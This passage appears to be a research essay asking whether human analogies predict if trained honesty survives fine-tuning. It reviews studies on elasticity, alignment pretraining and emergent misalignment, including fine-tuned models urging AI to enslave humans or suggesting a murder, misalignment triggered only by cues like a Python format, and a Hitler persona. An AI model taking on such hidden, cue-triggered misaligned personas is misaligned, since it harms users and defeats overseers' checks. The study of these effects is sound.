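A second objection is that a fact about people carries over to models only if its cause does too. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope imagines a company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers use ordinary hubcaps, so the explosions are no evidence about their cars. Pope is arguing against the comparison with evolution, but the same reasoning applies to the accountant.

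The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, which makes the missing causes easier to see. The columns below compare the accountant with a model under the upbringing mapping.

| | Accountant | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | Upbringing, then a sales course | Post-training, then later fine-tuning |
| What learning changes | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| During the new lesson | Most of her ordinary life continues | The model usually trains only on the new examples |
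| After the new lesson | Honest conduct keeps bringing rewards | The weights stay fixed |
| Outcome | She stays honest | Unknown |

Hesse distinguished similarities between the columns from causal relations within each column. The first two rows match well, but they support the conclusion only if they help explain why the accountant stays honest. If she stays honest because her ordinary life continues or because honesty keeps being rewarding, the model lacks what keeps her honest. *The alignment stability problem* raises the possibility that people keep their values only because of continuing rewards, such as a burst of dopamine when they make someone else happy.

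A closer match can make an argument weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that Mars might have had simple life. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars. Similarly, short, intensive fine-tuning may resemble a sales course more than longer fine-tuning mixed with ordinary conversations does, but the longer fine-tuning might preserve honesty better.

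If we knew every factor that determines whether a disposition lasts, the argument could be conclusive. The encyclopedia gives the example of used cars: if year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history completely determine what a particular buyer will pay, then two cars that match on all six must have the same price. Nobody has a complete list of the factors that determine whether honesty lasts, and we would also have to show that the accountant and the model match on every one.

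If the model lacks the cause of human stability, we lose one reason to expect its honesty to last, but that isn't evidence that its honesty will disappear. A model might stay honest for a reason that doesn't apply to people. Perhaps a very large network can learn the dealer's habit using weights that its honesty barely depends on.

People can also make good predictions from an analogy before they understand the causes. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as the colour of its light and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He called for an experiment to test this, though he knew of no causal link between this property and the other 12.

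### What the comparison can still do

The best defence of comparing models with people is that the comparison can suggest what to test, as the analogy did for Franklin. The encyclopedia distinguishes between an idea being probable and it deserving investigation. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing meperidine as a treatment for muscle spasms when he noticed that it made the tails of mice curve into an S. Researchers had previously seen this only with morphine, so he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. The curved tails were a good reason to run those tests, but not to give patients the drug before it had been tested.

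The accountant may stay honest partly because the course takes only 18% of her waking week. To test whether something similar holds for a model, we can fine-tune one copy on the dealer's 2,000 replies alone and another on those replies plus about 9,100 ordinary, honest conversations, so that the dealer's replies make up 18% of the second copy's examples. If continuing ordinary life helps preserve honesty in models too, the second copy should be more honest than the first about subjects other than cars. We can test this prediction without deciding whether post-training is an upbringing or a course, because the prediction comes from a possible cause of human stability.

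Another defence is that some human comparisons are better than others. Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is more informative about AI training than evolution, though he calls this "such a stupidly low bar". Brains and networks both learn by changing the connections they act with, whereas evolution changes the genome. The critic in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* also prefers brains, and points out that they have inspired several successful AI methods, including convolutional networks and experience replay, in which a system trains again on stored past events. The critic knew of no comparable success for evolution. Someone replied that this may not be a fair test, because researchers can get specific, publishable designs from studying brains but only general facts from evolution.

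Even if lifetime learning is the better comparison, that doesn't settle whether trained honesty lasts, because upbringing and adult instruction both happen within a lifetime and lead to opposite predictions. If we drop the last row of the evenly split example above and divide its 0.2 equally between the other two, the chance of robustness is still 0.50.

### Fixing the mapping in advance

To avoid choosing a mapping to suit the result, we need criteria that we can apply beforehand. Four are especially relevant.

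| Criterion | Question to ask | What it suggests about post-training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Does the stage alter something like a genome, lasting connections or passing activity? | It alters the weights that the model uses to act, as lifetime learning alters connections in the brain |
| Amount of information | How much does the stage add to what the learner already has? | It usually adds little compared with pretraining, so it looks more like a course than an upbringing |
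| Order | What has the learner already learned, and what comes next? | It follows a very broad education, like a course, but comes before later fine-tuning, like an upbringing |
| Update rule | How does each experience change the learner? | It uses gradient descent, as later fine-tuning does, so the rule gives no reason to treat one as upbringing and the other as a course |

A mapping based on amount of information has to match the proportions between stages as well as their rough sizes. A commenter on *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* compared evolution to the biases built into a network's architecture, which takes only kilobytes of code, and thought the context was closer to short-term memory than to a lifetime. The commenter was more willing to compare childhood to fine-tuning, but noted that people learn far more in childhood than their genes could hold, while fine-tuning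 adds only a small amount to what a model learned in pretraining.

The criteria can also conflict, and in the table the order of training gives conflicting results even on its own. Such conflicts are common with analogies. In 1785, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they resemble Earth in several ways, such as orbiting the sun and turning on an axis. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Susan Stebbing applied one sensible rule and found this fairly plausible because Reid claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill applied another and rejected it because we knew so little about the planets.

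One way to decide which criterion matters most is to start from a proposed cause of human stability. If we think people stay honest because they have had so much practice, we should give most weight to how much each stage of training adds. If we think they stay honest because their brains become less plastic, we should look at the update rule, especially whether the learning rate is lower in later fine-tuning than in post-training.

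The last step is to say what result would count against each mapping. We could ask the dealer's model 500 questions about subjects other than cars, before and after fine-tuning, and count the honest answers. A supporter of the upbringing mapping might predict that the share of honest answers would fall by at most 5 percentage points, and a supporter of the instruction mapping that it would fall by at least 20. If it fell by 12 points, both predictions would be wrong.

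## Do dispositions from pretraining survive fine-tuning?

On the instruction mapping, a base model's tendencies are like a person's character and post-training is like a course, so the tendencies should outlast post-training. They might still show in the finished assistant. They might also disappear and return during later training, as rooting did in the Brelands' pigs, or leave only a trace, like the adoptees' Korean. Experiments on models give some support to each possibility. They also show that longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage, which we would not expect of people.

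### Does a fine-tuned model spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models have elasticity, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They start from the fact that a good predictor of text is also a good compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, a standard coding method can store it in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Reducing the pretraining loss therefore shortens the compressed text.

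A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well. Suppose it has to handle an enormous pretraining set and a small post-training set, and someone adds a little new data. The model has to give up some accuracy, and it keeps the total length shortest by giving up most of it on the small set, where errors affect little text. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that invests in its one big city before its villages. Under some assumptions about the data, they derive a formula:

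$$F \propto |D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{D_i})$$

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and D_KL measures how far the model's predictions are from that dataset. F is the same for every dataset, so the new data moves the model furthest from the smallest one. In the same way, pulling on springs joined end to end stretches a soft spring more than a stiff one. If pretraining uses 500 billion tokens and post-training uses 4 billion, the pretraining dataset is 125 times larger, so new data that moved the model 0.001 away from the pretraining text would move it 0.125 away from the post-training examples.

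However, the derivation assumes the model trained on all the data together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and no longer uses the pretraining text. Constantinescu and colleagues' models trained on equal amounts of two languages, one after the other, and still lost almost all of the first, so the amount of data can't be the only thing that matters.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies a third of the way through, two-thirds of the way through and at the end. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. The later copies had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But a later copy has already passed through the earlier copy's state, which may make those answers easier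 to learn regardless of what the model learned in pretraining.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Google's Gemma to write positive film reviews or give safe answers, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models first trained on more examples started out better, but they got worse faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pretrained behaviour and resisting further change. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in versions of the TinyLlama model pretrained on more text.

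At face value, this supports the instruction mapping. But the pigs began rooting while their trainers were still rewarding them for something else, whereas these models were trained on the behaviour they ended up showing. Training on negative reviews would make a model more negative even if pretraining had no influence. More surprisingly, extra positive training led to a lower final score. A stronger test of elasticity would use later training unrelated to the behaviour being measured.

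### What fine-tuning hides and what it erases

A model can also stop showing a tendency while keeping what it needs to produce it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar so that they knew exactly which rules a model had learned.

In one version, a sentence begins as one of 24 symbols. Rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, and after four rounds there are 16, which are the tokens given to the model. Every symbol has six possible pairs, which work like synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols at the same level, so a reader who knows the rules can work backwards from the tokens to the original symbol.

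The researchers pretrained small transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. This is like teaching a model both "begin" and "commence", then training it on text that uses only "begin". Fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the deleted rules or mix in text from the full grammar.

At first, about half of the rules the model used in its own writing were deleted ones, but this share soon fell almost to zero. The model still understood the deleted rules, though. Its activations barely changed when the researchers replaced a pair in the text with a deleted synonym, and it could still use deleted pairs to predict what came next. This understanding broke down only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

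The rules closest to the tokens disappeared first. If each symbol keeps k pairs, the time to suppress the rules at level ℓ grows roughly as k^(ℓ/2). With three pairs kept, suppressing the rules at the top level takes about five times as long as at the bottom.

The fast and slow changes have different causes. Each batch of new text pushes the weights away from using the deleted rules, and these pushes add up. The batches also differ at random, which pushes the weights in directions that partly cancel out. With a learning rate η, a steady push moves a weight a distance of about ηt in t steps, while random pushes move it only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

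$$t_{\text{steady}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta}\qquad\qquad t_{\text{random}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take 10 times as long and the decay of understanding 100 times as long. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates across a tenfold range, and the timings fitted this prediction. In another test, they changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing against rules the model had already suppressed. Understanding still decayed on the same schedule, which suggests that random drift caused the decay. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could preserve the understanding without bringing the suppressed rules back into the model's writing.

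They found a similar pattern in real languages. A small model pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about step 100. When the researchers reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but it was much worse at relearning French later. English and Turkish gave similar results, but larger models that write computer code showed this delay only in some cases.

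This is close to what happened to the Korean adoptees, who no longer knew Korean but learned its sounds faster than other people. The similarity supports comparing pretraining to childhood, and fine-tuning to a move abroad rather than to an evening class. But the adoptees kept some trace of Korean for many years, while a model's trace fades if training on the new material continues.

The result also suggests a limit to elasticity. The deleted rules stayed out of the model's writing throughout fine-tuning, so a surviving trace did not bring the old behaviour back by itself, although it did make the behaviour easy to retrain. Ji and colleagues' negative examples may have retrained something that the positive examples had only suppressed.

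The grammar experiments mainly cover fine-tuning on data that leaves out part of what the model already knew. They don't cover reinforcement learning, and a rule of grammar is much simpler than honesty. Still, they give us a reason to doubt that an assistant loses the ability to write like a swindler when it stops doing so.

### Different models after the same training

Pretraining can also affect how a model responds to fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this with cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The study compared two models, OLMo and T5, whose biases differed after each received its own instruction training.

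For example, one test measured whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. The base versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to 0. After instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

To find out why, the researchers swapped the training data, so that OLMo learned from T5's instructions and T5 from OLMo's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on the same two datasets supported this finding.

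The instruction mapping explains this well. Two people with different childhoods can take the same course and come away with different habits, even if nobody could see a difference between them beforehand. But T5 and OLMo also differ in network design, so pretraining text may not explain all of the difference between them. The researchers didn't train the models to avoid these biases, so we don't know how well the biases would survive fine-tuning that opposed them.

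### Values in the pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, which Marks and colleagues cite, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems facing difficult choices.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other questions tested whether the effect carried over to scenarios without matching documents.

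| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

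The character mapping can explain this difference. Under Bayes' rule, the same post-training multiplies the odds of a good character by the same factor in both models, so the model with higher odds after pretraining should still have higher odds after post-training. If we use the test answers as a rough guide, the odds of a good choice before post-training were about 8 times higher in the model pretrained with the good examples, and about 5 times higher afterwards. The prompts differed between the two tests, so this comparison is approximate, but much of the initial advantage seems to have survived.

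The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI started out worst on the scenarios with matching documents, but after post-training it made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. We would not expect this if post-training simply updated the model from a worse starting point. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

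The timing doesn't look much like childhood either. When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, the post-trained model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. In a 20-year childhood, the last 1% would be about ten weeks. A model can therefore acquire values late in pretraining, which weakens Aydin and colleagues' case for building them in from the start.

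Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, which is the kind of test that elasticity needs. Ji and colleagues' theory predicts that even a small amount of new data should push a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, but all four models stayed close to the level they had reached after post-training. This supports the upbringing mapping, since the models kept what post-training had taught them after what amounts to an unrelated course. However, the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, so the result may not extend to later training that is harmful.

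Another reason for caution about how well these values survived is that post-training did little to oppose or reinforce them. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. Post-training also included no reinforcement learning, and in the test the models only chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The added documents lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

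### Compassion that faded

A smaller study found that dispositions survived fine-tuning much less well. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on about 2,700 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good results. Many were written like reports from research institutions. For comparison, they trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then received ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals.

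The researchers measured compassion with 26 questions about subjects such as farming and wildlife. Another model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considered the animals' interests.

| Ordinary training examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

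The documents' advantage fell from 36 points to 6, and then to a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's list of contributions that the gains survive ordinary fine-tuning.

Both copies improved between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, and the first lost its advantage because the second caught up, so the results don't show that the compassion disappeared. To measure how much of the documents' effect remained, we would need a third copy with the same ordinary training but no material about animals. The comparison between documents and questions is also uneven, because the first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the second from 0.19 million.

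Still, a drop of 29 points after 2,500 unrelated examples is large, and it conflicts with Tice and colleagues' results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may be responsible. For this comparison, they used the version of Llama that Meta had already post-trained, so training on their documents was a form of later fine-tuning, even though the documents looked like pretraining text. If they are right, presenting a lesson in pretraining-style text after post-training doesn't protect it the way learning it during pretraining does.

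Order can't be the whole explanation, though. In a separate experiment, they started from the base model, and training on ordinary demonstrations still greatly reduced its compassion, while reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not. The amount of text may matter more. Tice and colleagues' smallest set of documents contained about 500 million tokens, roughly 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's.

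Two other findings from the study support the character mapping. Documents that described AI assistants as naturally compassionate worked better than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, even though they never mentioned people, and this effect remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Both results make sense if the model was learning what sort of character the assistant is. But the study used only one small model, and nobody has checked the automatic grades against human judgement.

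### When to start teaching safety

Children usually learn to talk before their parents explain wars to them. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) mention this order in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* and test whether something similar helps models. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. At first, the text contained nothing harmful. From a chosen point onwards, it also included harmful material rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request.

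The researchers introduced this safety data at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. If pretraining were a 20-year childhood, 20% and 60% would be ages 4 and 12. With standard text generation, models that first received the data at 20% or 60% were often the safest, both as base models and after post-training. Models that never received it were the least safe as base models. Tice and colleagues similarly found that adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. In both studies, models that had only been kept away from bad behaviour did worse than models that had been taught why to avoid it.

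Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is about as unrelated to safety as the accountant's sales course is to honesty. Starting safety training around 20% of the way through pretraining now gave the best protection. They hypothesize that a model may need a general understanding of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety, and that lessons built on that understanding may be harder to remove later. Their experiments don't test this directly.

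The best starting point also depended on how the model generated its answers. Some versions of the data marked harmful text with a special tag, so the researchers could have the model write ten continuations at once and discard those most likely to lead to the tag. With this method, starting at 0% usually worked best, perhaps because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. But when attackers added text designed to break the model's refusals, starting at 20% or 60% worked better even with the tags.

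Models that started earlier also received more safety data in total, since a start at 0% meant receiving it throughout pretraining and a start at 60% meant receiving it for only the last 40%. More data alone can't explain why the middle starting points often did best, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of amount. The results give some support to comparing pretraining with childhood, because what a model learns first seems to affect what it learns from later training. They don't show a fixed window for learning, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added at the very end.

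### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) found cases where more pretraining made a model easier to disrupt by fine-tuning. Pretraining was unlike growing up in these cases, because people's personalities become more stable up to about age 25.

Springer and colleagues used OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights whose developers had released copies from different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving as it was trained on more text. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on school science questions. Its results were similar to those of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this decline after longer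 pretraining catastrophic overtraining.

To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. At first the benefit of more pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity. Beyond a certain point it often didn't, and models pretrained for longer were worse overall after the noise or fine-tuning.

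A simplified network shows how this can happen. Suppose it learns patterns in its data one at a time, starting with the strongest, and σₙ is the strength of the nth pattern. If someone then adds noise of size γ to a network of width d, learning the nth pattern changes the final loss by roughly

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Learning the pattern removes an error of σₙ², but noise then adds an error of 2dγ²σₙ. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.24, but learning a weaker pattern of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06, so the loss would be lower if training stopped before the network learned the weaker pattern. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning in these simplified networks when the new task is different enough from the old one.

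A lower learning rate limits the damage but can leave the model unable to learn the new task properly. The outcome therefore depends on how low the learning rate can go while the model still learns the task. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines this connection. Model size may also matter. Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, even at 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, whereas overtraining in the smaller model began at around 2,500, so larger models may not have reached that point.

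These tests measured abilities such as answering science questions, and honesty might behave differently. But they are evidence against assuming that long pretraining protects a disposition, as we might assume a long upbringing does. The result fits Buckman's evolution mapping better, because further evolution can undo old adaptations, but that mapping gives no reason to expect a longer history to make them easier to undo.

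Overtraining may also explain part of Ji and colleagues' evidence. They found that trained behaviour collapsed faster in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, and took this as evidence of a stronger pull towards the pretrained state. But if longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, the behaviour could collapse faster without any such pull. We could tell the two explanations apart by comparing the model with the base model after the collapse. Elasticity predicts that it will have become more like the base model, while greater sensitivity predicts that it will also have got worse at things the base model could do.

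## Do fine-tuned dispositions survive further training and new contexts?

The comparison to upbringing predicts that an assistant that learns one bad practice will keep the rest of its character. Tice and colleagues' models kept their character through unrelated training in programming. Training that conflicts with a model's character, like the car dealer's 2,000 replies, is a harder test, and researchers have run several similar experiments.

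### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises. In each, a user asked for simple code and the answer contained a security flaw, with no warning or comment. The code in one answer copied a file and then gave everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. GPT-4o had rarely written insecure code before the fine-tuning, but afterwards it did so more than 80% of the time on new exercises.

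The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Another model graded the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. In some, the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband could have him killed. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers.

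Three control experiments help to show what caused the change.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Weaker recent models | Insecure code | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | Secure code | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | The same insecure code, which the user requests for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | Almost none |
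| GPT-4o | Compliance with harmful requests | Almost none |

Training on secure code had no such effect, so code itself isn't the cause. Nor are the flaws alone, because training on insecure code had little effect when the user had asked for it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the code seems to reveal. The last control rules out a general loss of safety training as the cause. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but it didn't become malicious in other ways, while the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

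Other training data can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue about 15,000 number sequences, and removed the instruction from the resulting data. The sequences contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A model trained on them also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had a format similar to the training data. Other researchers trained models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

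### Does the model return to its pretrained state?

Some people think such fine-tuning removes a model's inhibitions and exposes the base model underneath. Elasticity would also lead us to expect a return to pretrained behaviour. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Because it answered every question with code, they worded the questions as part of a programming task. The base model often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code.

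The slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 conference version of the study, add a comparison in which the researchers varied the label that the chat format gives to the model's side of the conversation.

| Base model's training data | Label "Assistant" | Label "User_2" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 2.6% misaligned | 1.6% misaligned |
| Insecure code | 58.2% misaligned | 5.6% misaligned |

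A base model is therefore not normally malicious, so returning to that state wouldn't explain the answers. The tenfold effect of the label also suggests that the damage depends on which character the network is simulating, as we would expect under the persona selection model.

The surviving refusals point the same way, since a return to the base model should have weakened them too. (In other experiments, even small amounts of later fine-tuning have weakened refusals, sometimes when nobody intended it.)

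Post-training gave some protection, since the base model gave misaligned answers more often than its post-trained version when both were trained on insecure code. Betley and colleagues are cautious about the size of this gap, because every answer was part of a program, which makes it hard to tell a malicious answer from more insecure code.

### Would a person change this much?

We would expect a programmer who picks up a bad practice at work to keep her character. She might write careless code for years and still be kind to her friends. Evidence on first jobs and military service supports this, since neither changed people's personalities very much. By that standard, GPT-4o reacted very differently from a person.

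The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks people also turn against norms in general. If he is right, a person who learns to break one rule may come to reject the rest, and the model's reaction is less strange than it looks.

The two views may describe different people. A programmer who doesn't notice the flaws in her code has no reason to think differently about herself, but one who knowingly gives dangerous code to beginners thousands of times does. The training data is closer to the second case, because the user is a novice and the answer hides the flaw. We can learn little about people in that position from the studies of jobs and military service.

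In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans pointed out that the model only needed to be malicious in response to coding requests to do well in training. But the data included no examples of good behaviour elsewhere, so nothing in training discouraged the model from becoming malicious more generally. He compared this to catastrophic forgetting.

### The same examples with a different prompt

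Developers can reduce the damage without changing the bad examples. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, and leave it out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated this on a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

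Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. We can see the effect in the fine-tuning loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to answering in Spanish, and let z be the score that the network turns into this probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\qquad\qquad -\frac{d}{dz}\big(-\log p\big)=1-p$$

The second expression is how strongly a training example pushes the score up. If the model would normally answer an English question in Spanish 0.1% of the time, the push is 0.999. If the instruction raises that probability to 98%, the push is only 0.02, about 50 times weaker. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they remain unlikely and the model still learns them.

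The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. It did the same for two other datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and, for example, wrote insecure code even without the instruction.

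This result fits choosing a character better than drilling a habit. The inoculated model practised the same insecure code as many times as the other model and learned to write it, but the training spread less to its other behaviour. The character mapping explains this in the same way as it explains the misleading adverts for a class on fraud. An obedient assistant might also write insecure code when the prompt asks for it, so the code is weak evidence of the assistant's character.

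In tests by Tan and colleagues, the added instruction had to describe the behaviour to prevent the misalignment. One that closely resembled an effective instruction, but said only that users often ask for code and didn't mention errors, failed to prevent it. So did an unrelated string of symbols. These results count against a possible defence of the habit view, that the instruction works as a cue. Habits do depend on cues, and someone who always smokes with coffee may not want a cigarette with tea. But if the instruction were only a cue like the coffee, any fixed instruction should have worked.

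In another experiment, a model first learned that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training, so the effect depends on the behavior the model associates with an instruction.

Even so, inoculation is only partial evidence for the character mapping. It also works for speaking Spanish, which is hardly a matter of character, and Tan and colleagues' explanation in terms of surprise covers Spanish as well as it covers character traits. More generally, a model may learn less from whatever its context already explains, with character as one important case.

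### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

The dealer's model might also stay honest if its training included ordinary conversations, much as the accountant's life continues during her course. In a similar test, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026, *Conditional misalignment*) mixed the insecure code with helpful and harmless conversations in different proportions. They then asked the usual eight questions, both in the ordinary wording and with an added instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python, a format that resembles the training data.

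| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, ordinary question | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When insecure code made up 20% of the data, close to the share of her waking week that the accountant spent on her course, the model seemed almost unaffected on ordinary questions. But with the Python format, it gave misaligned answers almost as often as it did when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Mixing in ordinary conversations had mostly limited where the misalignment appeared.

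The cue can be a topic as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues made a set of recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a question about relieving boredom on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip.

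People's behaviour can also depend on context. Someone can be honest at home and crooked at work, but she usually cheats in ways that benefit her at work. By contrast, when the Python format was present, the models gave harmful advice and expressed extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas", or different characters for different contexts.

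Repairing the model afterwards worked better than mixing the data. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good conversations, its misalignment almost disappeared. With the Python format, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with none for the original model. The difference was real but small and came from only two of the eight questions. This is encouraging for developers, but it is also another sign that fine-tuned dispositions are easy to change, since the bad character was no more robust than the good one it had replaced.

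Inoculation also left some misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The inoculated model then gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions such as "You are a truthful assistant", while the original model did not.

The cues can be hard to predict. In one case, the training data included 90 personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the special format of those 90 answers. The researchers inoculated against this with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler unless an instruction triggered the claim, but the inoculation instruction triggered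 it nearly 100% of the time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered it, though less often.

That last result fits poorly with the character mapping. An instruction to avoid unexpected characters should make Hitler less likely, so the model must have learned partly from the words themselves. The results also varied widely between training runs, and far fewer cues worked after training with a different inoculation instruction.

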